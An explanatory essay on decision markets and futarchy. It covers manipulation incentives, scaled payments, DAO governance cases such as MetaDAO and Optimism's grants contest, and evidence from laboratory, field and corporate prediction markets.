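Rasmont argues that random settlement, a proposed fix for decision selection bias, makes manipulation far cheaper. In his example, a government must give a contract to either Pork, Inc. or Honest Little Guy, and Honest Little Guy would do the better job. Conditional markets estimate welfare under each contractor. In 1 per cent of cases, a coin flip determines the contractor, and the bets on that contractor count. In the other 99 per cent, all bets are refunded and officials make their own choice, but they pick the contractor with the higher market price 80 per cent of the time.

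If Pork keeps its price higher, it wins the contract through the officials' choice with probability 0.99 × 0.8, or 79.2 per cent. Its bets count only when the coin picks Pork, which happens 0.5 per cent of the time. If B is the value of the contract and L is what Pork loses when its bets count, its expected gain is

0.792B − 0.005L.

This is positive as long as L is less than 158.4B, so Pork can risk about 160 times the value of the contract. That figure is a little too high, because officials who ignore the higher price 20 per cent of the time would sometimes choose Pork anyway. Manipulation raises Pork's chance by 0.99 × 0.6, or 59.4 percentage points, which would still justify risking about 119 times the contract's value. An honest trader who buys contracts on Honest Little Guy has only a 0.5 per cent chance that they will count. With a one-month wait and 4 per cent interest, she would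 ignore any mispricing below 67 per cent.

A decision market with full-support randomisation removes this advantage by dividing each payment by the probability that it counts. The probability here is 0.005, so every gain and loss becomes 200 times larger. Suppose Pork has to buy a million contracts at 60 cents when they are worth 50.

| How the bets settle | Pork's average loss | Most Pork could lose |
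|---|---|---|
| Always, if Pork wins the contract | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Only if the coin picks Pork | $500 | $600,000 |
| Only if the coin picks Pork, with payments 200 times larger | $100,000 | $120 million |

Traders who sell to Pork expect to gain whatever Pork loses, so scaling raises their reward from $500 to $100,000. Pork could still rationally risk $158 million on a $1 million contract, but that sum would now move the price only as much as $792,000 did before.

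The difficulty is that Pork would have to post $120 million in collateral, and the sellers $80 million, for bets that will probably never count. Letting them trade on credit would not solve this, because the losers might not pay. One proposal is to sell traders claims that pay $1 only if the coin picks Pork. Each claim should cost about half a cent, so Pork could cover its collateral for $600,000 and the sellers could cover theirs for $400,000. Whoever sold the claims would need to be able to pay out, but could spread the risk over many markets. The contracts that Wang and Pfeiffer designed have much the same effect.

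Scaling therefore solves the problem in Rasmont's calculation, but it requires a very well-funded insurer. It doesn't help if Pork profits more from the contract than honest traders can make it lose.

### Paying an expert to set her interests aside

A decision maker who knows what an expert stands to gain from the decision can adjust the expert's pay. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park or a private banquet hall. The mayor asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall.

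Suppose the forecaster gets a $100 kickback if the mayor rents the hall, and the mayor rents it if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40 per cent. The forecaster is also paid $1,000 times her quadratic score. If she believes the chance of rain is 33 per cent, reporting 40 per cent lowers her expected payment for the forecast by 2,000 × 0.07², or $9.80, but earns her the $100 kickback, so she will lie.

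Boutilier's solution, which he calls a compensation rule, is to subtract what the decision is worth to her:

payment = S(report, weather) − her benefit from the decision.

The mayor pays her $100 less after renting the hall, which cancels the kickback and leaves her with only the score. Boutilier proved that every payment that makes honesty optimal has this form: a proper scoring rule minus what the forecaster gains from the decision.

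The forecaster might refuse to take part. If she thinks the mayor will rent the hall without her advice, she can say nothing and collect $100. To be sure of an answer, the mayor must leave her at least as well off as under her favourite decision, whatever she believes about the weather. The cheapest way to do this is to pay her $100 if the ceremony is in the park and nothing if it is in the hall. Adding a small quadratic score gives her a strict incentive to be honest. Advice is therefore cheapest from someone who shares the decision maker's goals, has little at stake, or can't refuse to answer.

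The mayor will probably have only a rough idea of the kickback. Boutilier shows that if the decision maker knows each of the expert's possible benefits to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. This limit falls to δ if the decision maker estimates every benefit at the same point in its range, such as the midpoint.

Suppose the mayor subtracts $100 when the kickback is really $120. Getting the hall chosen is then worth $20 to the forecaster. Moving her forecast by x costs her $2,000x² on average, so she will move it by at most 10 percentage points. She will lie only if she thinks the chance of rain is between 30 and 40 per cent, where the mayor has no strong preference between the venues. If the hall becomes $50 worse for the mayor with each point below 40, the lie costs the mayor at most $500. Higher stakes would reduce this loss further, and the mayor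 needs them only for forecasts near 40 per cent, since other lies don't change the venue.

This model is easier than the choice between builders because everyone will see whether it rains, wherever the ceremony is held. A council that hires Alder never sees how Birch would have done. The council could still subtract an adviser's outside benefit from her pay under a decision scoring rule, giving her the same incentives as an adviser with no stake. An anonymous market can't do this, because nobody knows which trader is Birch's owner or what the contract is worth to her. Boutilier sketches a market version for traders with known interests, but the sponsor may have to pay each of them enough to take part.

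### Proposals designed to pass

A person who writes a proposal can also influence the outcome traders are betting on. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes one attack that starts with a useful proposal. Someone asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that will cost them $180,000 to deliver. They keep the price of the "if passed" token at 1.02 by buying what other traders sell, although the token would be worth only 0.99 if they took the money and did nothing. If others sell them 4 million tokens, doing nothing costs them $120,000 in trading losses, so they skip the work. If others sell them 10 million, doing nothing would cost $300,000, so they deliver, which makes the tokens worth what they paid. Heavy selling therefore makes the proposer do the work, but the traders who sold because they expected no work gain nothing. A contract that requires delivery would prevent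 the attack.

Vague proposals can deter opponents from trading. Suppose a proposer asks for $750,000 for a confidential deal and keeps the token's price at 1.02. A sceptic thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the deal is bad, in which case selling a million tokens would earn her $26,000. If the deal is good, the same sale would lose her $60,000. She expects to lose $8,400, so she doesn't sell, even though she thinks the deal is probably bad.

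A proposer can also make rejection worse by threatening harm. If a firm that supports trading in the token says it will leave unless it gets an overpriced grant, the "if failed" price drops. Passing the grant may then be better than rejecting it, in which case the grant passes. An organisation that always refused such threats might receive fewer of them, but it can't commit to refusing them if it uses a market to decide each proposal separately.

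Another trick is to leave an important detail open until after trading starts, as with the marketing campaign that might include a major exchange. If the organisation approved the campaign only when the exchange joined, it would have a 20 per cent chance of gaining $600,000, or $120,000 on average. But because passing is evidence that the exchange has joined, the campaign can sometimes pass even when it hasn't. With no hurdle, the campaign's overall chance of passing could reach 44 per cent before its average gain fell to zero.

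If traders price this correctly, the organisation does no worse on average than if it had rejected the campaign. But it misses out on the $120,000 it could have gained by making the proposer settle the detail first. A proposer who also buys tokens to push the campaign through undermines the trick, because passing is no longer a sign that the exchange has joined.

The post suggests rejecting proposals that withhold important details. It also suggests following the market's recommendation in a large random share of cases and cancelling all bets in those cases. In the rest, the decision maker would choose at random and the bets would count. This is essentially the arrangement in the Pork, Inc. example, so without scaled payments it would make outright manipulation cheaper. Reviewers could screen out most of these attacks, but they could also approve their own bad proposals and block other people's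 good ones.

### Decision makers who trade

Dynomight mentions in passing that the chair of Tesla's board could bet in the markets on keeping and dismissing Elon Musk, then make whichever choice won her more money.

Suppose a chair knows that her firm's shares will be worth $105 if she dismisses the chief executive and $100 if she doesn't. The conditional market prices are $104 for dismissal and $90 for keeping the chief executive, and she buys 10,000 shares in each market. Dismissal would earn her $10,000, while keeping the chief executive would earn her $100,000 and cost the firm's owners $5 a share. If she also owned 18,000 ordinary shares, her loss on them would cancel the extra $90,000, so a large enough stake in the firm removes her incentive to make the worse decision.

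This complicates Hanson's suggestion that people with inside information should trade to reduce decision selection bias. Even if the chair's purchases move both prices to their correct values, she still holds the shares she bought cheaply. Other traders may stay away because she controls whether a bet against her counts. A binding decision rule would stop her from choosing after she has traded, though she could still try to move the prices. A simpler precaution is to bar the decision maker from trading but allow other insiders to trade.

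### Manipulation in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested manipulation in a laboratory market for a single asset, whose traders had different clues about its value. They offered some traders a bonus based on the median price. These traders made inflated offers, but the others allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices were as accurate as without the bonus. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan point out in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* that such markets did not combine the traders' information fully even without manipulators. They also describe a 2013 experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter in which manipulators made prices completely uninformative. The forecasts of inexperienced people who watched those prices were negatively correlated with the truth.

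Choo and colleagues designed a market that worked well without manipulators, then added some. In each of their 14 sessions, eight traders and four managers played 14 rounds. In each round, one of three states was true. Half the traders were told that one of the other two states was false, and the other half were told that the remaining one was false, so together they had enough information to identify the true state. They traded three assets, one for each state, and only the asset for the true state paid out. The managers saw the prices of all trades and voted on a policy. They gained 400 points if they adopted the policy that matched the true state, lost 400 if they adopted another, and gained 100 if they kept the status quo.

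In about half of the rounds, two of the traders could earn 1,000 points if the managers adopted a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, everyone knew when two traders had this incentive. In the others, the managers and remaining traders knew only that there was a 50 per cent chance of it.

| | Highest price was right | Votes for the right policy | Votes for the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
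| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 88% | 2% |
| No manipulators, but others were unsure | 95% | 71% | 13% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Manipulators, but others were unsure | 68% | 47% | 21% |

Suspicion alone made the managers' decisions much worse. When there were no manipulators but the managers were unsure, their votes would have earned 237 points on average, compared with 374 for always following the highest price. When there were manipulators, the managers' votes would have earned less than the 100 points from always keeping the status quo, while following the highest price would have earned at least 130. The managers could also have used the gap between prices. In the rounds with manipulators, the highest price was at least four times the next highest in 28 markets, and the option with the highest price was the right choice in 25 of them.

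Manipulation was also profitable. The manipulators earned an average of 605 points when everyone knew about them and 667 when the others were unsure. They would have earned 250 if they had left the market alone and the managers had chosen correctly.

In this experiment, traders who corrected a price made money whatever the managers decided. A conditional market might do worse, because it refunds trades on actions that aren't chosen, and refunds would have given these traders less reason to oppose the manipulators. Teschner and colleagues studied a market whose prices determined the action, but their traders had no outside stake in the choice. Their conclusion that a second trader eliminates manipulation is therefore weak evidence that one would stop a contractor with $1 million to gain.

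### A field experiment on Manifold

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how long a false price lasts outside the laboratory. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they placed bets on Manifold, where users traded play money they could turn into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they made a single bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, in another they lowered it by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing.

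| Time since the bet | Gap between raised and lowered prices | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 points | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

In contrast, the effect of large bets seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes in Colin Camerer's racetrack experiment, published in 1998. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racetrack bettors may have agreed more closely about the horses because the same horses race repeatedly. On Manifold, many traders may have treated the new price as information. When the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, 47 per cent of the gap disappeared within a week, compared with 23 per cent for other questions, though the difference could be due to chance. Markets with more traders also recovered faster. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, which had 56 on average,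 37 per cent of the gap disappeared within a week.

The researchers repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, this time moving prices by 4 points with bets that cost only $15.72 on average. The gap shrank, perhaps faster than before, but remained on each of the six days with complete data.

These were small bets by people with no interest in the outcome, and no decision depended on the prices. A real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts, which Rasooly and Rozzi think would increase the effect. But she might attract more opposition, since other traders would have more reason to watch a market used to award contracts. Moving the price by the same amount would cost much more in a larger market, but Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that the change would last longer because other traders would need more money to reverse it.

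## Decision markets in crypto organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that holds its money and makes its decisions through software on a blockchain, usually with token holders voting in proportion to their holdings. DAOs were the first to adopt binding decision markets because the software that holds their money can also act on the market's prices, and because their tokens are already traded, so the token price can serve as the outcome measure.

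Some people in the industry had also lost patience with voting. In *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, Weiss (2026) quotes an investor who thinks DAOs spent ten years "rediscovering the hard way that direct democracy is a bad idea".

### MetaDAO's rules

MetaDAO, which started in November 2023, runs decision markets for itself and for other organisations on the Solana blockchain. It also helps young companies raise money by selling tokens, on condition that decision markets control most of what they raise. MetaDAO pays Hanson 0.1 per cent of its tokens to be an adviser.

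Solana Compass' *MetaDAO* describes the current rules, based on the platform's documentation. Anyone can write a proposal, and it opens for trading once supporters have staked enough tokens on it, by default between 200,000 and 1.5 million. Supporters can withdraw these tokens at any time. Half of the organisation's trading pool then moves into a "pass" market and a "fail" market, and people trade the organisation's token in both for three days. The software compares the average prices in the two markets, and limits how far each average can move at every update so that a sudden jump near the end has little effect.

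A proposal from outside the team passes only if the "pass" average is at least 3 per cent higher than the "fail" average. A team's proposal passes unless the "pass" average is more than 3 per cent lower. Each organisation can change these thresholds.

The 3 per cent hurdle is high for routine business. If an organisation's tokens are worth $20 million in total, an outsider's proposal has to raise their value by about $600,000 to pass. The rule for teams is more lenient. In principle, a team could pass ten proposals in a row that each lower the token's value by 3 per cent, for a total loss of 26 per cent.

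Averaging also has a drawback. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* points out that the first day of trading counts as much as the last, although most people pay attention only towards the end. Suppose the "pass" price is 1 per cent higher for two days and 6 per cent higher on the third, once people have studied the proposal. The average gap is 2.7 per cent, which is too small for the proposal to pass. Giving the last day more weight would fix this, but it would also make manipulation easier, because a false price would not have to be held for as long.

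The markets don't have complete control. In a disclosure filing, MetaDAO says that any three of a small group of key holders can together upgrade the software and cancel or remove proposals. It plans to give up these powers eventually.

### How much money the markets control

Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published in October 2026, reports that decision markets govern $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of about $2.3 million each. Galaxy invests in crypto, so it has an interest in the sector's growth. According to MetaDAO's documentation, there have been 96 proposals across 14 organisations since 2023. A member of its team said 26 companies had raised $46 million through the platform in 2026, which suggests that many of them have not yet used a market to make a decision.

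Trading volume in these markets was very small until recently. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* put the total on MetaDAO at $2.26 million from May 2024 to early 2025. But Sanctum, a Solana project, attracted 1,648 participants over four proposals, more than two much larger DAOs drew to their votes in all of 2024, though some may have joined in the hope of getting free tokens.

### Three contested decisions

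In October 2025, MetaDAO's team proposed selling $6 million of new tokens to two venture capital firms, DBA and Variant. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* (2025) gives the price as $4.08 a token, 30 to 40 per cent below the market price. People traded about $879,000 in the conditional markets, and the proposal failed.

The new tokens would have diluted existing holders by 7 to 8 per cent. At a discount of 30 to 40 per cent, holders would have directly lost about 2 to 3 per cent of the token's value, and the firms' money and connections would have had to make up that loss. MetaDAO's token rose more than 16 per cent when the proposal failed, far more than the direct loss, and a successful token sale by another company on the platform also helped the price. The rise is therefore poor evidence of what the deal would have cost.

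DBA's co-founder, Jon Charbonneau, later accepted that the discount was too large. He also thought posting exact terms was a mistake and suggested that teams set limits on the price and then negotiate privately, as company boards do.

The second case was an attempted theft. On 31 July 2026 someone proposed sending nearly all of the $1.57 million treasury of Umbra, a privacy project, to their own wallet. According to Blockworks' *The Market Said No*, the attacker pushed up the "pass" price with a series of small purchases, then sold $103,600 of tokens in the "fail" market, which drove that price down to $0.26. Other traders responded with a sale of $86,000 in the "pass" market and 67 trades over the next eight minutes, which put the "pass" price below the "fail" price again. The attacker soon stopped, and the proposal failed with the "pass" price 17 per cent below the "fail" price. In all,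 people traded about $358,000, of which the attacker spent about $135,000.

The attack was easier to oppose because it targeted both markets. If the attacker had only bought "pass" tokens, anyone who sold to them would have received a refund when the proposal failed, like the traders who bet against Birch's owner. But people could also buy "fail" tokens at an artificially low price, and those purchases counted once the proposal failed. A trader who sold "pass" tokens and bought "fail" tokens stood to gain whether the proposal passed or failed.

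A month earlier, an attacker had bought about $4.4 million of tokens in BonkDAO, which uses ordinary token voting. The attacker approved their own proposal when hardly anyone else voted, and took an estimated $20 million. The contrast favours markets, but Umbra's defence was easier than most. Everyone could see that giving away the treasury was a bad idea, and MetaDAO's key holders might have cancelled the proposal anyway. Umbra's treasury was also worth more than eleven times what its attacker spent, so a richer attacker could have afforded to continue.

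The third decision liquidated the treasury of Ranger Finance, a trading company. In March 2026, holders of its tokens accused the company of misstating its 2025 revenue to attract investors and proposed returning its money to token holders. SolanaFloor (2026) reports that the proposal passed after three days of trading and that $5.04 million came out of the treasury and trading pools. A liquidation is relatively easy for traders to judge. The "pass" token is worth its share of the cash, so they only need to decide whether the company would be worth less than that if it carried on.

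Supporters said the decision proved that investors could get their money back from a failing team. Critics said impatient speculators had cut off a young company that needed time. Ranger later shut down, and SolanaFloor reports that Ranger's head named the liquidation as a major cause, along with the later hacking of another platform, Drift. Nobody knows what Ranger would have done with the money, so the closure does not show that the critics were right. Ranger's staff and suppliers lost from the liquidation, but the token price, which is the outcome measure, reflects their losses only if those losses affect token holders.

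### What a token price measures

A token price settles bets quickly, as a share price does, but *Futarchy, Today* (Hajjar, 2024) gives three reasons against using it: confounding, doubts about fundamental value, and the risk of a beauty contest. The last refers to John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to people trying to guess which face other judges will find prettiest. A trader may buy "pass" tokens because she expects others to like the proposal, even if she thinks it will achieve nothing. Alex Hajjar works at Butter, which builds decision markets around measures other than token price.

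General swings in crypto prices usually move the "pass" and "fail" prices together without changing the difference between them. They make that difference misleading only if they are related to the decision, as the state of the economy is in the bronze bull example. However, they can still make a difference of 3 per cent hard to detect when few people trade.

Buyers' confidence is harder to deal with, because a decision can change the price by changing what buyers believe. In September 2026 Sanctum's market approved destroying 259 million tokens held in reserve, about a quarter of the supply. This earned Sanctum no money, but it assured buyers that nobody would later sell those tokens or give them away. If the price rises because of that assurance, then the decision caused the rise.

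Suppose buyers cannot tell whether a DAO has good managers. Its token is worth $1.00 if it does and $0.80 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. A wasteful proposal would cost $0.01 a token and has a 40 per cent chance of passing. Buyers think badly managed DAOs approve wasteful proposals more often, so they put the chance of good management at 20 per cent after approval and 70 per cent after rejection. The token then trades at $0.83 after approval and $0.94 after rejection.

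Only 1 cent of the 11-cent difference is waste. But a holder who plans to sell next week loses all 11 cents if the proposal passes, because buyers can see the decision but can't tell how good the managers are. The conditional prices are therefore the right guide for her. A holder who keeps the token until everyone knows how good the managers are loses only 1 cent. A DAO that is about to raise money by selling tokens is in the same position as the holder who sells next week, while one that exists to fund research is closer to the holder who waits.

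This also complicates the usual remedy for decision selection bias, which is to make decisions at random. If buyers knew that a coin flip had made the decision, they would learn nothing from it about the managers, and the difference would be 1 cent. Random decisions would therefore hide the effect on confidence that the first holder cares about.

Readers of *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* disagreed about how much of this effect is causal. One reader thought that approving one overpriced payment would invite more, and cited the economist David Friedman's argument that a victim who once pays a small tribute has no natural place to stop. The post's author replied that every later proposal must still pass the same test, so approving one does not weaken the defence against the next. If approval only reveals that the DAO was already easy to exploit, the lower price is partly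 decision selection bias. Who is right probably varies between organisations, and none of the published figures separates the causal effect from the selection bias.

### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism, which supports a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain, tried a different outcome measure in 2025. It used what Hajjar calls conditional funding markets, which fund the projects with the best forecasts. Forecasters predicted how much each of 22 projects would add in 84 days to the value of assets deposited on the Superchain if it received a grant of 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The five projects with the highest forecasts would receive grants. Optimism's Grants Council ranked the same projects separately.

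Forecasters used play money, though Optimism promised OP tokens to the most successful. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people made 5,898 trades, after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly nine in ten of the 430 forecasters were new to Optimism's governance.

| Rank | Markets' ranking, with forecast increase | Council's ranking, with score |
|---|---|---|
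| 1 | Rocket Pool, $59m | Extra Finance, 34 |
| 2 | SuperForm, $48m | Rocket Pool, 27 |
| 3 | Balancer & Beets, $47m | SuperForm, 26 |
| 4 | Avantis, $44m | Gyroscope, 19 |
| 5 | Polynomial, $41.2m | Reservoir, 17 |
| 6 | Silo, $41.2m | Balancer & Beets, 16 |

Deposits in the markets' five choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point. The markets' five included the two best performers but also the worst project on either list.

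The forecasts were far too high. They totalled $239 million for the five winners, but the actual increase was about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the favourite, stayed at zero. People had apparently confused deposits of its token with deposits in its own system. The average error was about $42 million per project, while the forecasts for Polynomial, which won a grant, and Silo, which didn't, differed by less than $0.1 million.

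Optimism suggests several reasons why the forecasts were too high. Participants bet play money, so they had little to lose by exaggerating. The markets' starting level may also have influenced them, and projects had a reason to bid up their own forecasts. These errors would matter less if they had inflated every forecast equally, but Rocket Pool's position at the top shows that they did not.

Members of the council also objected to being used as the comparison. One wrote that they had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, and had left some voting slots blank. A commenter on *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* also complained that members had to predict growth without seeing how projects would spend the grants. Optimism answered that the council was free to run its usual process. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how the markets would compare with a well-informed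 council. The member who mentioned the spreadsheet suggested comparing the markets with a random choice of projects.

The contest also compared projects by their total growth with a grant, but a funder who wants to know what a grant achieves needs to know how much growth it adds. A project that would grow by $50 million without a grant and $51 million with one would beat a project whose growth would rise from $5 million to $15 million, though the second grant adds ten times as much. A second set of markets, on growth without a grant, would have shown how much each grant was expected to add.

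Optimism recognised this in its *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* and tried to estimate the grants' effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares projects just above a cut-off with those just below it, which should otherwise be similar. But four of the five projects just below the markets' cut-off received the same grant from the council. Optimism warned that small numbers, spillovers and changing crypto prices ruled out firm conclusions about cause.

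### A simulation without traders

In *Futarchy in decentralized science*, Weidener and Shilina (2025) studied the voting records of 13 DAOs that fund scientific research, then tested whether futarchy would have made the same decisions on past proposals at one of them, VitaDAO. They didn't use token price to measure success because the tokens of young science DAOs are thinly traded and their prices are affected by general crypto sentiment. Instead, they gave each proposal its own measure, such as money raised or whether a new company launched. Futarchy's choice matched VitaDAO's actual decision on every proposal tested.

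This is weak evidence, because nobody traded. Weidener and Shilina made both forecasts themselves, knowing how the votes and the projects had turned out. For "pass" they entered the actual result, and for "fail" they estimated what would have happened otherwise. If a proposal had led to a new company, for example, they assumed that rejection would have meant no company. Almost any approved proposal that achieved something would pass this test. A rejected proposal has no actual result to enter under "pass", so the method is worst at identifying good proposals that voters rejected. Weidener and Shilina acknowledge that they did not test a real market, whose traders would have had to predict the results in advance.

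### What a fair comparison would need

Comparing MetaDAO's companies with other crypto projects would not show whether using markets leads to better decisions, because founders who accept a capped budget and the threat of liquidation probably differ from those who refuse. A popular token sale is evidence only of demand for the tokens.

A DAO could instead assign proposals at random to a market or a token vote and compare how its token price changed afterwards in each group, but it would need a lot of proposals. Suppose token prices over the following three months typically vary by 50 percentage points for unrelated reasons. If all 96 of MetaDAO's proposals had been part of such an experiment, half in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points. An improvement of 3 per cent per decision, the size of MetaDAO's hurdle, would be far too small to detect.

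## Decision markets in firms, public agencies, science and forecasting sites

Outside crypto, organisations have mostly used markets for advice, and most of the questions were ordinary forecasts that didn't compare alternative actions. They are still useful evidence, because a firm whose simple markets fail is unlikely to do better with conditional ones.

### Google, Ford and Koch

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of fuels and basic materials that the published version calls Firm X. Google let all its employees bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. Ford asked staff in marketing, engineering and design to forecast weekly sales and the appeal of new car features. Koch picked a small group to bet on the economy, commodity prices and politics.

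| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Average trades per market | 262 | 62 | 9 |
| Reward | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Raffle for a few $100 gift certificates | Recognition |

Ford already employed an expert to forecast sales. Over 13 weeks and six vehicle lines, the market's average squared error was 26 per cent lower than the expert's, so its typical error was about 14 per cent smaller. With so few forecasts, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Markets also had lower squared error than in-house experts at Google (by 27 per cent) and Koch (by 8 to 9 per cent). But those experts were only choosing the thresholds for the bets, and may have put in less effort than Ford's forecaster.

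Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about deadlines. A contract that paid $1 if a project finished on time cost about 24 cents too much, after allowing for other biases. People working on the project and their friends tended to bet on the optimistic outcome, while more experienced traders bet against it. The bias had largely faded by 2007, whereas Koch's prices showed almost no bias from the start.

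At least once, prices in Google's prediction market led managers to act. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would fail again. An executive told a company meeting that the odds had prompted managers to rethink the team and the kind of candidate they wanted. They made the hire that quarter. Nobody had asked the traders whether a different plan would work better, so the managers worked out the changes themselves.

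### Ford's markets in new features

Ford's feature markets came closer to a decision market. Focus groups are expensive, and Ford wanted to know which ideas would do well in them. It opened 48 markets, each on one feature. Each contract paid $1 in play money if enough people in a focus group wanted the feature at a stated price, and trading in every market started at 50 cents.

Contracts with high prices were priced roughly right, but those with lower prices seemed far overpriced. A curve that Cowgill and Zitzewitz fitted to the 5,996 trades implies that contracts bought at 80 cents paid about 76 cents on average, while contracts bought at 50 cents paid only about 23. Features that traded below their opening price never attracted enough interest. The pricing pattern was similar after the first hundred trades in a market, so slow early trading doesn't explain it.

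In 2013 Cowgill and Zitzewitz believed that Ford had shown every feature to a focus group, so they treated all the zeros in the data as real failures. Ford later told them that customers never saw some of the features, and that it may have refunded bets on those features that the data recorded as worthless. They corrected the error in the published version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), whose summary reports an optimism bias only at Google. The earlier summary had also named Ford.

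Rasmont, who devised the bronze bull example, suspects that the apparent optimism was decision selection bias. An employee might think a built-in vacuum cleaner is a stupid idea, but if Ford decided to test it, the idea might be better than it looked. The employee should therefore pay more for a bet that counts only if Ford runs the test.

The data fit the economists' explanation better. Suppose employees give the vacuum cleaner a 20 per cent chance of success, but would raise this to 40 per cent if they learned that Ford was testing it. They should pay 40 cents. If their estimates are right, 40 per cent of the features that trade at this price and reach a focus group will succeed. Because of selection, the price is too high for features that Ford doesn't test, but it should be accurate for those it does. Selection alone therefore can't explain why low-priced features never succeeded. Counting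 refunded bets as losses could explain it, whether or not traders had allowed for selection.

This doesn't rule out selection bias or some genuine optimism like Google's. Ford said only that it may have refunded the bets, and the published results don't separate tested features from untested ones. To measure selection bias, Ford would have had to test some of the unpopular features too, preferably a random sample.

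After about two weeks, Ford changed the rules so that contracts paid according to the market's own closing price. This made trading a Keynesian beauty contest, in which traders try to predict what other traders will think. Rasmont says Ford was worried about revealing which features it had tested and how customers had reacted. The change protected that information but removed the link between the prices and customers' opinions.

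*Ford Taps Cloud-Based Prediction Market* (Needle, 2011) reports that Ford stopped work on a vacuum cleaner and a bike carrier after traders in its prediction markets showed little interest in them. Ford said this saved time and development costs, which is probably true, but nobody knows how many customers would have bought either product.

### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 the US government nearly opened a market that could have estimated the effects of its foreign policy. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, had been developing this Policy Analysis Market since 2001, and Hanson helped design it. The designers planned for about 10,000 users, who would bet on political developments in the Middle East, the welfare of the United States and special events of current concern.

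Traders would also have been able to bet on combinations of events. In the designers' tests, combined markets did better than separate markets for each event. Officials could have used the prices of combinations to calculate conditional forecasts, such as the chance of unrest in a country if American troops left. Because the forecasts would only have been advisory, officials could still have based decisions on secret reports, which could have biased the forecasts.

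On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan told reporters that the Pentagon's planned Policy Analysis Market would let people bet on assassinations and terrorist attacks. The project's website had faint sample screens in the background, and small parts of two of them showed possible bets on the assassination of Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Wyden called the project "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon announced its cancellation within a day, before the market could be tested.

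John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA unit responsible, left the agency two weeks later. In the meantime, an offshore exchange had opened a market on whether he would lose his job (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004, *Prediction Markets*).

### Choosing which experiments to repeat

The best test of a decision market outside crypto comes from social science. Repeating published experiments is expensive, so researchers must choose which ones to repeat. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used traders' prices to choose most of the experiments they repeated in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*.

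Researchers opened a market on each of 41 online experiments that the journal *PNAS* had published between 2015 and 2018. Traders bet on whether a replication, usually with many more participants, would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The 162 social scientists who traded each received $50 to bet with, and they made 4,412 trades in total.

The researchers promised to repeat the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 picked at random from the 17 in between. Every experiment therefore had some chance of being repeated. Each of the 17 in between had a 2 in 17 chance, so bets on it paid 8.5 times as much if the researchers picked it.

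| | 12 highest prices | 12 lowest prices |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 86.6% | 29.6% |
| Successful replications | 10 (83%) | 4 (33%) |
| Margin of error | 52% to 98% | 10% to 65% |

The prices clearly carried some information, but with only 12 experiments in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. The result also depends on the definition of success. Under another test, an experiment fails if the new effect differs significantly from the original. Six of the high-priced experiments failed this test, compared with only 3 of the low-priced ones. The test is easier to pass when the original experiment was small and its result imprecise. The traders weren't betting on this test, but someone who wanted to know whether the published effects were the right size would have learned little from the prices.

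The same people had estimated each experiment's chance of success in a survey before trading opened, and their average estimates were almost as accurate as the market prices. The correlation with the results was 0.48 for the survey and 0.51 for the market. The average squared error was 0.202 for the survey and 0.188 for the market, compared with 0.25 for giving every experiment a 50 per cent chance. Holzmeister and colleagues say a survey may be the more sensible choice because it takes less work.

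In earlier replication projects, such as the four that *Predicting replicability* analyses, traders forecast the results of a fixed list of experiments, and their prices didn't affect which ones researchers repeated. The newer study shows that prices can still be informative when researchers use them to choose experiments. But choosing replications avoids many of the difficulties of other decisions. Repeating an experiment doesn't change whether the original finding was true, and a random choice requires only one extra replication, whereas a company that chooses at random might have to hire the wrong chief executive.

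The selection rule also favoured experiments that traders were confident about. Researchers who want to learn as much as possible might prefer to repeat those priced near 50 cents. Only two experiments from the middle group were repeated, too few to show how accurate the prices were there.

### Questions and games on forecasting sites

Metaculus and Manifold both host conditional questions. On Metaculus, users can forecast the same outcome twice, once assuming an event happens and once assuming it doesn't. The site cancels the forecast whose condition turns out to be false. On Manifold, a market's creator can refund the bets if the condition turns out to be false.

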